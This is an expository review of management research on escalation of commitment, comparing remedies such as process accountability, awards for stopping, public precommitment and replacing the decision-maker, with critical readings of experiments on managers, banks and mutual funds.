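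A better rule for the valve would have been to withdraw it whenever continuing was worth less than cashing out. Continuing was worth 38% of the cash on offer in the first study and 23% in the second, so neither would have looked like a near miss. But this rule depends on a forecast rather than on market share, which is easy to measure. A hopeful manager can usually find a reason to raise a forecast, so the company would need someone else to prepare it.

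## The 1992 comparison of techniques and the failure to replicate process accountability

An organization could change how a manager expects others to judge her decisions, rather than restrict those decisions with spending limits or rules. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared this approach with several others in one study. Participants made an investment, received bad news about it, and then decided how much more to put in.

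*Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment* (Pala, Vriens and Vennix) lists the six techniques in the comparison. Some were meant to help people think more accurately about the second decision, and others to reduce their need to justify the first. The last three in the paper's table could have either increased or reduced escalation.

| Technique | What it involved | Among the three most effective? |
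|---|---|---|
| Thorough decision-making | Outlining the advantages and disadvantages of each option before deciding | No |
| Minimum targets | Writing down target levels that would lead to a change of policy if the investment missed them | Yes |
| Threat reduction | Easing people's worries about having to justify themselves | Yes |
| Self-diagnosticity | Telling people that their decisions were a reliable sign of their ability | No |
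| Process accountability | Telling people that others would evaluate how they reached their decisions | Yes |
| Outcome accountability | Telling people that others would evaluate how well their first investment worked | No |

Outcome accountability, the expectation of being judged by results, tended to increase investment. The study appealed to people designing company appraisal systems because it seemed that the same manager would put more or less money into a failing project depending on what her superiors said they would evaluate.

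The poor results of thorough decision-making are harder to explain, because listing advantages and disadvantages should have helped if careful thought reduces escalation. One possible reason is that people who want to continue can fill the list with reasons for continuing. Simonson and Staw suggested that people may need to be directed to the right parts of a decision, rather than given general advice to think hard.

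Pala and colleagues later tested something similar. Students played a director of a supermarket chain who strongly supported a discounting strategy, and could invest up to €1 million in it. After bad news, some received a list of the important factors in the business, some received a diagram showing how those factors affected one another, and the rest received neither. Those without an aid invested an average of €624,000 the second time, compared with €489,000 for those with the list and €433,000 for those with the diagram. Only the diagram group differed significantly from the group without an aid, and the diagram and list groups did not differ significantly from each other. The averages cover 116 of the 168 students, in groups of 38, 47 and 31, so the result could also have been affected if some groups lost more students than others.

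Comparisons like the one in 1992 are still rare. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias. None directly compared interventions aimed at decision-makers (training, warnings or feedback) with interventions that change how the choice is set up. Only five of the 32 experiments that tested only the first kind took place outside a laboratory or online study.

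### What people read when an experimenter makes them accountable

Experiments usually create process accountability with a few sentences of instructions. Moser, Wolff and Soucek print their instructions in full in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*. Participants played a manager responsible for a trainee, and the instructions began, "Your task is to make good decisions." Participants were told to gather information carefully and weigh the arguments for each option. At the end, they would have to explain the quality of their decision-making to a committee of experts from the personnel headquarters, who might ask, "Which principles have directed your activities during the training program?"

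The accountable group understood that they would have to explain how they had arrived at their decisions. When asked about this before the task began, they averaged 6.04, compared with 3.42 for everyone else. But besides announcing an evaluation, the instructions told them to gather information and said that the committee considered them the best person to judge the trainee's progress. If they then searched more carefully, they may simply have been following instructions.

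Other researchers used a more concrete procedure in an experiment described by the Rotterdam School of Management (RSM). Process-accountable participants had to write a justification for an investment, knowing they would be evaluated on the quality of their reasoning. Outcome-accountable participants were evaluated only on how close they came to the optimal amount. When the optimum is known, researchers can also count investing too little as an error.

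Researchers had good reasons to expect process accountability to work. A manager who expects to be judged by results can vindicate a failing project only by turning it around, so she has a reason to continue. If she expects to be judged on her reasoning, she can stop the project and still defend her decision. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a related argument, that responsibility for results can make people so anxious about evaluation that they cling to sunk costs. Many scholars therefore recommended process accountability, which they expected to encourage reflection and learning.

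### Two experiments that found nothing

In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) set out to extend the 1992 findings by testing whether the two kinds of accountability interact. This matters in practice because most managers have to answer for both their reasoning and their results. But the first experiment, which followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, did not reproduce the 1992 effects.

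A second experiment had more participants and a stronger accountability manipulation than the one used in 1992. Again, neither kind of accountability had an effect.

The second experiment answers two obvious objections to the first, that the sample was too small or that participants didn't feel accountable enough, but it does not prove that the effect is exactly zero. The replication of Staw's experiment by Dhanda and colleagues had 400 participants, which gave a margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations either way. An experiment that precise could miss a small benefit but would be unlikely to miss a large one.

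The failure to replicate also applies to outcome accountability. If judging managers by results doesn't make them escalate, organizations have less reason to stop doing it, and results give them information that a well-argued justification may not.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested accountability, so their results don't directly count against minimum targets or threat reduction. But the findings on those two techniques come from the same 1992 study as the accountability finding, and each needs support from other studies. Later experiments on minimum targets, including the valve studies, have had mixed results.

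### Whether the effect comes late

Moser and colleagues make the best case for keeping process accountability. They argue that an accountable person may at first continue longer, because she needs enough information to defend a decision to stop. For example, a supervisor who dismisses a new employee after one bad report will have trouble explaining the decision to a committee, and she can learn more only by keeping the employee. Process accountability should therefore reduce escalation mainly in the later stages.

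They tested this with 76 university students, after excluding 12 others who had taken part in a similar study and five who had not understood every word of the scenario. Each student played a manager at a chemical company who was mentoring a trainee, Max Mayer, on a 22-month programme. In each of eight stages, the student saw an inbox of five or six items about Mayer. Most were bad news, such as a missing report, and one or two were positive or neutral. The student could open items or go straight to a decision to keep, dismiss or transfer him.

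A control group read that a committee had selected Mayer. The other two groups read that they had chosen him, and one of these also received the accountability instructions. On average, students kept Mayer until the fourth stage, and the group that had chosen him without being accountable kept him longest. At each stage, the control group's odds of keeping him were less than half of that group's (p = .03), which is a clear responsibility effect.

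The evidence for accountability itself is weaker. Moser and colleagues tested whether the groups fell into the expected order, with the control group stopping first, the accountable group next and the unaccountable group last. This test was significant (p = .03), but it depends almost entirely on the gap between the control and unaccountable groups. Neither was held accountable, so the test could be significant even if accountability had no effect. A second test compared the unaccountable group with the other two combined. It also mixes the effect of accountability with that of responsibility, and it fell just short of significance (p = .07).

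A rough estimate from the published figures is that accountability itself reduced the odds of keeping Mayer by about a third at each stage, since the accountable group was about halfway between the other two. With so few students, the margin of error easily includes no effect.

The evidence that the effect comes late has a similar problem. Moser and colleagues used the third stage to separate early decisions from late ones, then applied each test to the late stages only. The table shows how much each version improved the fit of their statistical model, with higher numbers meaning a better fit.

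| | All stages | Late stages only |
|---|---|---|
| Unaccountable group against the other two | 3.35 | 5.47 |
| All three groups in the expected order | 5.05 | 4.23 |

One test fits better when limited to the late stages, and the other fits slightly worse. Neither directly tests whether accountability had a larger effect late than early.

The results on information search are stronger, but they are hard to reconcile with an effect that appears late. Accountable students were less likely than unaccountable ones to favour good news about Mayer, mainly in the early stages. Favouring good news was associated with keeping him, also mainly early on. If accountability works by making people search more fairly, it should therefore make them less likely to keep him early on. Moser and colleagues have to assume that the wish to gather more evidence cancels out this effect at first.

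Researchers also disagree about whether people who escalate their commitment search for information in a biased way. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no such bias in three experiments. Moser and colleagues reply that the bias develops only over repeated decisions, and the students in their study did favour good news more often in the later stages. Averaged over the whole task, however, the students slightly favoured bad news.

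If the effect does come late, an accountable manager in a real project would spend more money while she gathered evidence, and Moser and colleagues warn that each decision to continue gives her another commitment to justify. The tactic would then suit projects where waiting costs little. A late effect can't explain why Simonson and Staw found an effect and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not, because their 2021 study followed the original procedure as closely as possible.

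Mayer was always a poor trainee, so the study could count only late stops, not false ones.

### Where process accountability helps judgement

Process accountability may still help with some decisions. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) describes three studies in which people used several clues to judge an outcome. People accountable for their process did better than people accountable for their outcomes in simpler tasks, where each clue added or subtracted a fixed amount, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on another.

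Their explanation is that process accountability helps people analyze how much each clue is worth. It doesn't help with the other main way of judging, comparing a whole case with remembered ones. When clues interact, adding them up gives the wrong answer however carefully people do it. The benefit also varied with people's analytical intelligence and thinking style.

The valve case in the previous section was close to a simple task because the analyst's report gave each of three factors a fixed weight. In many troubled projects, the weight of one factor depends on another. A six-month delay may be harmless if a competitor is also late, and fatal if the competitor is about to launch. Process accountability might help a company that has reduced its decision to a weighted checklist, but someone still has to decide whether the checklist fits the project.

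De Langhe and colleagues studied how accurate people's judgements were, not whether people would abandon something they had chosen. Their distinction between simple and complex tasks also doesn't explain the failed replication, since a close copy of the 1992 materials should be about as complex as the original.

In some circumstances, process accountability could make escalation worse. Markman and Tetlock compared people accountable for their decision process with people accountable only for results. The process-accountable group put less money into investments that had nearly failed and more into investments that had nearly succeeded. A manager who has to explain her reasoning may find it easy to defend putting more money into a failed investment by arguing that it almost succeeded.

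The effect of accountability also depends heavily on who hears the manager's explanation. *Do the Right Thing* describes how accountable managers can favour information that their own group finds acceptable over more accurate information. In an advertising agency, for example, the research department may expect numbers while the creative department expects empathy and personal judgement. A manager whose reviewers admire persistence could prepare carefully, satisfy them, and still continue with a failing project.

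*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, criticizes the experimental research for ignoring what a form of accountability signals about the relationship between the evaluator and the person being evaluated. An employee asked to justify every step could conclude that her manager wants to understand her work, or that he doesn't trust her. A student in an experiment who will never meet the committee has little reason to care about the committee's motives.

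### Making failure less threatening

Threat reduction depends less on careful reasoning. If people continue because stopping would make them look incompetent, an organization can try to make stopping safer. Simonson and Staw did this by telling participants that the bad results of their earlier decisions did not reflect their intelligence (Sabel, 2025, *Essays on Management Accounting*).

Sabel also cites two later studies that support the idea. Heng and colleagues (2003) found that people escalated less after being assured that their superior's opinion of them would not depend on the project's outcome. Mahlendorf (2015) found that managers felt less threatened by a project's failure when their organization allowed for failure, and that this reduced escalation. However, *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989), which was conducted in a working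 organization, did not support lowering the risk of failure.

Reassuring managers that they won't be blamed for a failed project could backfire. If they also won't be blamed for losing more money before they stop, they have less to fear from continuing. An organization might avoid this by rewarding the decision to stop, and some companies have tried it. Coca-Cola has an award that stresses "killing zombies", its term for ending products that don't work. The manufacturer W.L. Gore celebrates with beer or champagne when a team ends a project that hasn't worked out. NASA's "Lean Forward; Fail Smart Award", by contrast, mainly recognizes people for taking the risk.

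Sabel tested both kinds of award in an online experiment with 264 people in the United States, most of whom had at least six years of work experience. They played project managers at a fictional company, CleverClean, and earned 1% of the project account's final balance. They first chose between two cleaning robots, a riskier one with an expected profit of 4 million lira (the experiment's currency) and a safer one with an expected profit of 3.5 million.

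Some participants had read that the company gave a "Courage Award" and watched a video from an award ceremony. One version of the award praised managers who dared to start a highly innovative project, while the other praised managers who dared to "pull the plug" on a failing one. To win either version, a manager had to start the riskier project and end it promptly once failure was imminent. The prize was worth only 2,000 lira, or ten cents.

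A year later in the story, a new competitor had appeared. Continuing with the riskier robot would cost another 1 million lira, and its expected profit had fallen to 0.32 million. A participant could expect to earn 53,200 lira by continuing and 60,000 by switching to another project. Sabel adjusted the alternative's profits so that the 60,000 was the same with and without an award. Participants then rated how strongly they would recommend continuing, from 0 to 100.

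| | No award | Award for risk-taking | Award for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the riskier robot at the start | 47% | 73% | 74% |
| Average recommendation to continue with it | 62.7 | 53.2 | 44.0 |

The award for stopping significantly reduced the recommendation to continue (p = .013), but the award for risk-taking did not (p = .20). Sabel concludes that only the first kind reduces escalation. The results don't distinguish the two awards as clearly as that implies, because the gap between them was only about nine points, and a rough calculation from the reported tests suggests that it was not statistically significant.

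The awards also changed who made the second decision. Only people who had chosen the riskier robot could win, so Sabel measured escalation only among those 165 participants. Without an award, fewer than half chose the riskier robot, and they may have been bolder people who were also more willing to risk continuing.

To see how much this could matter, suppose the same 47% would have chosen the riskier robot in every group, and the award for stopping had no effect on their later recommendations. The other 27%, who chose it only because of the award, would then have to recommend an average of about 11 out of 100 to bring the group's average down to 44. That is very low, so the award probably did reduce escalation, but the true effect may be smaller than 19 points.

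Both awards made people feel safer about admitting failure, with no significant difference between them. If that feeling were enough to make people stop, the awards should have worked equally well. Sabel argues that the award for risk-taking also made people feel safe to experiment, which encouraged them to give the robot another chance. People who felt safer to experiment did recommend continuing more strongly. But they were asked how safe they felt only after they had decided, so some may have been explaining a choice they had already made.

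A simpler possibility is that participants took the award for stopping as an instruction. They learned from it what the company admired, and they were reminded of the prize when they had to decide. An award that worked this way would still be useful to an organization, but it would not show that reducing the threat of failure was responsible for the effect.

An award for stopping can also lead managers to stop projects they should continue. In Sabel's experiment, the 2,000 lira award was as much as a manager would earn from another 200,000 lira in the project account, so she would gain by stopping a project worth up to 200,000 lira more to the company than the alternative. The robot was always the worse option by the time participants had to decide, so the experiment could not show whether an award would tempt them to abandon a good project. A real ceremony, with colleagues applauding, might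 tempt managers much more than ten cents.

The award made no measurable difference to people who continued at first and then faced a second decision. By then, the results had worsened again, and the experimenters had lowered the chance of receiving the award to 50% to reward prompt stopping.

### The trust that stopping can cost

A company can promise not to punish a manager for stopping, but it has less control over what her colleagues think of her. Charles Dorison, a management scholar, discusses this problem in Georgetown University's *Research Explores How to Maintain Trust When Pivoting From Failing Projects*. Executives on training courses repeatedly told him and two colleagues, Chris Umphres and Jennifer Lerner, that abandoning a commitment was politically damaging. In 2021, the three researchers published evidence that agreed with the executives, showing that people place more trust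 in decision-makers who escalate than in those who stop.

If people do trust a leader less for stopping a project, the fear of looking bad is partly accurate, though most of the remedies above treat it as something an organization can remove with the right assurance. A manager who needs her team's cooperation on the next project may have a sensible reason to continue the current one a little longer, even though the company loses money by it.

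Dorison and Ariella Kristal then looked for a way for leaders to stop without losing that trust. They expected that explaining sunk costs and why stopping was the right decision would be enough, but this was surprisingly ineffective. Perhaps the listeners already understood the argument and were judging something else, such as whether the leader keeps her word.

Precommitment did work in research that Dorison and colleagues published in 2024. They define it as a public pledge to change course if a specific thing happens. Dorison gives the example of a manager who launches a marketing campaign and says at the start that she will switch to a new strategy if sales have not reached a certain level after three months. If sales fall short, she keeps her word by stopping the campaign. The pledge doesn't have to be binding, though Dorison recommends putting it in writing.

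A public pledge of this kind is a stopping rule that leaders set for themselves and announce to others. Some of the executives in the experiment by Boulding and colleagues ignored their own stopping rules. A public pledge removes one reason for doing so, because the leader can follow the rule and still look reliable. Even if people trust leaders who stop as pledged, that does not show that pledges make leaders stop sooner.

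Kristal and Dorison also found, unexpectedly, that leaders who announced in advance what would make them change course could seem less confident and have less motivated followers at the start of the project. A manager who is still trying to recruit people or win a budget therefore has a reason to keep her stopping rule private.

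## Replacing the decision-maker: laboratory and workplace experiments

A company can let someone other than the manager who started a project decide whether to continue it. A successor who did not make the first choice has nothing to justify and breaks no promise by stopping. Barry Staw and Jerry Ross recommended this in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1987. A company could replace managers partway through a project, or plan from the start for one person to approve it and another to decide whether it continues. Staw and Ross also suggested making failure less threatening by telling a competent manager that her decision had been a good one at the time.

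### A lost sale at an engineering firm

Dunegan and colleagues tested both ideas with 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. The firm's management helped write the case to resemble a decision their staff often faced. Each participant played the general manager of a real division that had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. The division had spent $60,000, and the client now seemed likely to buy from a competitor.

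Half the participants read that they had authorized the spending themselves, and half read that their predecessor had. The feedback also varied. Some read that the person responsible had shown good judgement and spent only $60,000. Others read that the situation could be viewed as a disaster and that the person had shown poor judgement.

Everyone could then either stop or spend the last $40,000 for a 20% chance of getting the whole $100,000 back. Stopping meant a certain loss of $60,000, while continuing meant an average loss of $80,000. Participants also stated the lowest chance of success at which they would continue.

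| | Chose to continue | Lowest acceptable chance of success (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Original manager, praised | 21 of 31 (68%) | 29.1% |
| Original manager, criticized | 9 of 29 (31%) | 48.6% |
| Successor, predecessor praised | 11 of 28 (39%) | 40.9% |
| Successor, predecessor criticized | 15 of 30 (50%) | 39.6% |

Replacing the manager helped only when the feedback was positive. After praise, successors were 28 percentage points less likely to continue than original managers (p = .03, by a rough calculation from the counts). After criticism, they were 19 points more likely to continue, though that gap could be due to chance. Overall, 50% of original managers and 45% of successors continued, so changing managers without considering how the company treated them would have achieved little.

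The last column of the table is more informative because it can show both kinds of error, stopping too late and stopping a project worth continuing. Spending $40,000 for a chance of recovering $100,000 breaks even when that chance is 40%, and successors' average threshold was almost exactly that. Praised managers would have continued at odds that lose money. Criticism led to the opposite error, since criticized managers would have turned down a 45% chance, which is worth $45,000.

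Individual answers varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 22 points in every group. Another 18 people gave no threshold, and 14 of them would have continued whatever the odds. Some may also have thought the client was worth more than the case stated. If winning the sale was worth over $200,000 to the firm, even a 20% chance justified spending the $40,000.

Dunegan and colleagues recommend keeping the original managers and describing disappointing results in negative terms. This fits their results for a failing project, but it would be risky as a general policy because the criticized managers became so cautious. Managers who expect criticism also have a reason to hide bad news. The experiment could not test for this because everyone in it received accurate figures.

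Praise increased escalation, whereas reassurance reduced it in the earlier studies, possibly because the messages differed. Simonson and Staw told people that bad results did not reflect their intelligence. The engineers read that the spending had been well judged, and may have taken this as evidence that the sale was still worth pursuing. Consistent with this explanation, praised managers saw less risk in spending more, and the feedback had no such effect on successors.

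### Successors who already favour the project

A successor who is not responsible for a project can still like it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, argue that such preferences explain the responsibility effect. People who choose an option usually prefer it, but only some of the people who inherit it would have chosen it themselves. Those who inherit it therefore invest less on average, even if nobody is trying to justify an earlier choice.

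In two experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, people who had made the first choice favoured it more strongly than people who had inherited it, and those who favoured it invested more and persisted longer. Responsibility for the first choice had no further effect once preferences were accounted for. People who had inherited the choice and preferred it behaved much like people who had made it themselves.

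As a hypothetical example of choosing a successor, suppose people who favour a failing division give it $9 million of a $20 million budget, and people who favour the other division give it $6 million. The original manager favours the failing division. Successors picked at random are evenly split, so they give it $7.5 million on average. If the company instead promotes from a team in which 90% favoured the failing division, successors give it $8.7 million on average, and changing the manager reduces investment by only $300,000.

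In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, responsibility raised investment even after good results, when there was no mistake to justify. The preference account can explain this too, because the inheritors in that study took over a choice the researchers had assigned, and many of them presumably would have picked the other division.

Other evidence suggests that preference is only part of the explanation, because it did not account for the whole responsibility effect in either the poker experiment or the 2012 meta-analysis. Biyalogorsky and colleagues favour the preference account because participants with little involvement in the valve launch but a favourable first opinion behaved like those who had launched it. However, their data did not rule out a separate effect of responsibility.

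Responsibility may also change how people read the evidence. In two of their 2012 experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that people responsible for the first decision evaluated new information in its favour, which partly explained why they invested more. A successor who relies on her predecessor's summary could inherit that bias, so she would do better to see the original figures.

If the preference account is right, a company could reduce escalation by appointing a sceptic, but the sceptic would also invest less in a project that deserved the money. In a research proposal summarized in the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, Schulz-Hardt raised a similar objection to the whole field, arguing that researchers who test remedies only on failing projects can't tell whether those remedies reduce bias or make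 people more cautious.

### Whether the benefit lasts

A new manager has no decision of her own to defend until she approves more money. *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022) replicated Staw's experiment and extended it to examine what happens over time. The first of its two experiments found no evidence that the effect was stable. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, classifies the overall outcome as mixed in its online atlas of replications.

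Most experiments on replacement end after the successor's first decision, but real projects go through many. Suppose a failing project has four reviews, and the original manager has a 10% chance of stopping it at each one. Suppose also that a successor has a 30% chance of stopping it at her first review, but then becomes as committed as her predecessor was.

| Who decides | Failing projects still running after four reviews |
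|---|---|
| The original manager throughout | 66% |
| One successor, whose advantage disappears after her first review | 51% |
| One successor, whose advantage lasts | 24% |
| A different successor at every review | 24% |

An experiment that ended at the first review could not distinguish the second row from the third. If the advantage fades, a company could appoint a new person for every review, but the effects of any excess caution would then accumulate. If each newcomer had a 10% chance of ending a sound project, they would end about 34% of sound projects over four reviews. The company would also lose what each manager had learned every time it replaced one.

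### Successors who identify with their predecessor

A successor may feel a need to justify a decision she had no part in making. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, tested this in three experiments with undergraduates. They were interested in cases such as that of Lyndon Johnson, who inherited a commitment of 16,000 American troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, a fellow Democrat under whom he had served as vice-president. The number reached 537,000 near the end of Johnson's administration.

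The first experiment used a version of Staw's task. Students learned that BG, a college-aged man, had invested $5 million in a company's consumer division, which then did worse than the other division. They had to divide another $10 million between the two. Some first imagined what BG had thought and felt when he made his decision, while the others were told to judge it objectively.

In the second experiment, students wrote about a typical day in the life of a man called NS. Some had to see the day through his eyes, and the rest received no special instructions. They then learned that NS had hired Ken Arnold, who went over budget on his first big project and failed to win an important contract. The students decided whether to give Arnold a pay rise of up to 5% and up to four bonus days of holiday.

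The third experiment used the investment task again, this time with economics students, who should be better than most people at ignoring sunk costs. They learned nothing personal about the first decision-maker. Before the task, some wrote about a time they had worked with others, and some about a time they had worked alone.

| | Students | Connected successors | Other successors | Effect size (d) | Approximate 95% range |
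|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined BG's thoughts and feelings | 55 | $5.29 million | $3.87 million | 0.58 | 0.04 to 1.12 |
| Saw a day through NS's eyes | 54 | 0.23 (standardized score) | −0.23 (standardized score) | 0.59 | 0.05 to 1.13 |
| Wrote about working with others | 33 | $5.45 million | $3.33 million | 0.96 | 0.24 to 1.68 |

All three results point in the same direction, but the samples are very small. The approximate ranges, calculated from the effect sizes and sample sizes, run from almost no effect to a very large one. With 55 people in two nearly equal groups, a difference must reach about d = 0.54 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size can detect a modest effect only if it overestimates the effect.

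The effects also look too large compared with the effect of making the decision oneself, which they are supposed to imitate. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, people who had chosen a failing division gave it 7% more of the budget than people who had inherited it. Gunia and colleagues report gaps of 14% and 21% of the budget between two groups who had all inherited it. The participants and procedures differed, but it would be surprising if writing about teamwork committed people to a stranger's decision two or three times as strongly as making the decision themselves.

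The results have other possible explanations too. Taking another person's perspective might make students kinder in general, including to Ken Arnold. In the first and third experiments, the comparison groups were told to be objective or to recall working alone, and these instructions could have lowered investment instead of the connection raising it.

In the third experiment, Gunia and colleagues looked for vicarious justification by asking students how they felt about themselves after seeing the bad results. Those who had written about teamwork averaged 3.00 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.67 for the others, and this difference statistically explained part of the gap in investment. But 3.00 is the middle of the scale, so on average these students felt neutral about themselves and had little damage to their self-image to repair.

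Gunia and colleagues advise organizations to bring in true outsiders, because colleagues often share a department, background or identity. The advice is plausible, and it applies to how a company organizes a handover as well as whom it appoints. A successor who spends a week hearing how her predecessor saw the project spends longer taking another person's perspective than any of these students did. She may still need the week, because the predecessor knows things that are not in the files.

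### New leaders for existing teams

Replacing a manager leaves the team in place, and much of the commitment to a project may lie with the team. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *New boss?* describes two experiments by Hanna Kalmanovich-Cohen, Matthew Pearsall and Jessica Siegel Christian in which only the leader changed. In the first, 44 teams of three business students ran a simulated food truck for six weeks, choosing where to send it and for how long. Halfway through, half the teams received a new leader who had been working on the same task with another team. All the teams discussed their results, but those with a new leader changed their strategy more.

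The second experiment is more useful because it tested whether changes were better, not just bigger. It involved 255 students in 50 teams that had worked together for most of a semester. They played consultants helping a business with falling revenue, and received feedback on how well each of their tactics was working. Half the teams got a new leader between the second and third sessions. These teams were less likely to put more into failing tactics and more likely to replace them with better ones, and they scored higher on average.

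The higher score suggests that teams dropped bad tactics selectively, since abandoning good and bad tactics alike would not be expected to help. According to *The Effects Of Leadership Change On Team Escalation Of Commitment* (2018), new leaders helped by prompting the team to reflect and to correct errors rather than invest more. Christian explains that a team with a new leader has to give reasons for what it is doing. If that is the main reason new leaders help, a team might get some of the benefit by keeping its leader and explaining its plan to a visitor.

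The new leaders came from outside the team, but they had just spent several sessions on the same problem and may have brought ideas that worked elsewhere. The experiments therefore don't show that someone new to the subject would do as well.

### Projects approved with an option to stop

Sometimes the original manager may be the better person to decide. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) studied projects presented as real options, which give the right, but not the obligation, to change course once some uncertainty is resolved. The first description of such a project includes the later decision and the event it depends on.

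For example, a product might cost $5 million to launch, with an even chance that a rival will enter the market within a year. If the rival stays out, the product is worth $12 million. If it enters, continuing is worth $1 million, but the company could sell the equipment for $3 million. Assuming the company will continue either way, the forecast average value is $6.5 million, or $1.5 million after the launch cost. With the option to sell included, it is $7.5 million, or $2.5 million after the launch cost. The manager can also see from the second forecast, before she starts, that she should watch for the rival's entry and that selling is part of the plan.

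Across several studies, people who received the first information in this form saw later news about the key event as more negative and more important. They escalated less, the reverse of the usual responsibility effect. Boulding and colleagues conclude that in such cases a company should keep the same decision-maker. This qualifies the result of the 1997 experiment with executives, in which replacing the decision-maker was among the most effective remedies.

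The finding makes sense if managers carry over their early beliefs. A manager who approved a single optimistic forecast carries over the optimism, while one who approved an option also carries over the warning. A successor who arrives after the rival has entered never formed that expectation. The danger is again a false stop, because someone primed to treat an event as important and bad may overreact if it turns out to be only slightly bad. For instance, the rival might enter with a poor product, and continuing might still be worth $4 million.

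### Choosing a successor

Planning to replace the decision-maker can also change how people propose projects. Bruggen and Luft (2016), in *Cost Estimates, Cost Overruns, and Project Continuation Decisions*, ran an experiment in which subordinates proposed projects to superiors who funded them in stages. New superiors were more sceptical than continuing ones when a subordinate whose project had gone over budget asked for more money. But subordinates anticipated this. They counted less on later funding, concentrated on getting the first payment, and understated their costs more, so initial overruns became larger.

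The researchers, quoted by the American Accounting Association, explain that a change of superiors can weaken a subordinate's incentive to build a reputation for reliable forecasts. A subordinate who will face the same superior next year has a reason to be honest now. A company that separates the two decisions could restore some of that incentive by giving each new superior a record of how accurate the subordinate's past estimates have been.

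The evidence favours a successor who knows the subject but has no stake in the project and no strong view of it. The new team leaders who did well had already worked on the same problem. A successor who supports the project is likely to continue much as the original manager would, while one who opposes it may stop a project that should go on. The company could check candidates' neutrality by showing them the original options, without saying which one it chose or how it turned out, and asking how strongly they prefer either. The evidence for also requiring personal distance from the predecessor is weaker, since it comes from 142 students in three small experiments, but if two candidates are equally good, the company loses little by choosing the one who is not the predecessor's friend.

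## Replacing the evaluator in banks and investment funds

Researchers can use bank lending to study replacement with real money at stake. When a borrower misses payments, the bank has to keep deciding whether to admit that the loan is failing. It sets aside money for a loss it expects, which is called a provision, and later writes off whatever it no longer hopes to collect. If a bank has lent $1 million and expects to lose $400,000, a provision for that amount reduces its profit by $400,000. Banks make thousands of these decisions, and researchers can compare them with how much the borrowers later repaid.

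Managers can also delay reporting loan losses. Tomy (2017), in *Competition and Use of Discretion*, notes that managers at small American banks have considerable discretion over loan-loss provisions, which depend partly on what managers privately know about their borrowers.

A new evaluator could help a bank recognize a bad loan sooner in two ways. The new evaluator might see the loan more clearly than the person who made it, or that person might admit the problem sooner, expecting someone to check. The second effect could occur even if the successor never arrives.

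### New executives and bad loans

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. They expected banks to become less committed to problem loans after senior managers left. Executive turnover did predict larger loan-loss provisions and more write-offs.

This is a correlation, since nobody assigned new executives to banks at random. Bad loans might have led banks to replace their executives, but Staw and colleagues found no sign that provisions or write-offs predicted turnover. Something else could still cause both the turnover and the recognition of losses. For example, directors or regulators may learn about bad loans before the accounts show them, then demand both a new chief executive and a larger provision. American Banker's *The Rise and Fall of a Community Banker* describes conditions that could produce this pattern.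 California's bankers' association counted 47 chief executives who had left Southern California banks within a year, though not all under pressure. Loan problems were rising, and a banking lawyer said that regulators were pressuring boards, which responded by replacing their top executives.

Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives leave when they reach retirement age, regardless of how well the bank is doing. Their successors still increased provisions for future bad loans, so a change of executive probably causes more provisioning. But the successors also cut lending, and the banks' share prices fell afterwards.

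It is less clear that these successors were correcting escalation. A bank can disguise a bad loan by lending the borrower enough to keep up the payments, a practice known as evergreening. Sarkar concludes that evergreening does not explain the results. If so, the larger provisions may reflect the successors' caution or self-interest more than loans their predecessors had evergreened.

A successor has a reason to overstate expected losses on the loans she inherits. Suppose she sets aside $600,000 for a loan on which the bank should expect to lose $400,000. Her first year looks $200,000 worse than it should, but she can blame her predecessor. If the loan then loses $400,000, the extra $200,000 goes back into profit in a later year, and she takes the credit. If larger provisions are used as the measure of de-escalation, her excess provision would count as a success.

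Provisions and write-offs are also only accounting entries. A bank can make a provision for a loan and keep lending to the same borrower, or write off a debt long after it stopped lending. The California results therefore show that banks with new executives recognized more losses, but not that they lent less to failing borrowers.

### Fund managers who inherit losing shares

Researchers can study successors more closely in investment funds, where they can see which shares a new manager keeps. In *Inheriting Losers*, Jin and Scherbina (2011) studied new mutual fund managers by sorting shares into ten groups by recent performance. New managers sold the worst group at a higher rate than any other, even after the researchers accounted for what continuing managers did with the same shares. Comparing the groups matters because a new manager may sell many shares of all kinds to make room for her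 own choices.

A 2005 draft of the study, described in Finance Professor Blog's *Change is Good or the Disposition Effect Among Mutual Fund Managers* (2005), covered only funds that had replaced their whole management team. In the first quarter after the change, new managers sold a median of 100% of each inherited holding in the worst group, meaning they sold at least half of those holdings completely. The median for continuing managers was 16.75%. Some of that gap will reflect new managers selling inherited holdings in general, so it overstates how much they singled out losers.

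Selling the losers helped the funds' performance, which suggests that at least some of the previous managers had held on too long. Jin and Scherbina also found that managers hired from outside sold losers more readily than those promoted from within. This is consistent with the idea that successors who identify with their predecessor are more likely to keep failing investments. The results can't show why the old managers held on. They may have been unable to ignore sunk costs or avoided admitting a mistake to protect their careers.

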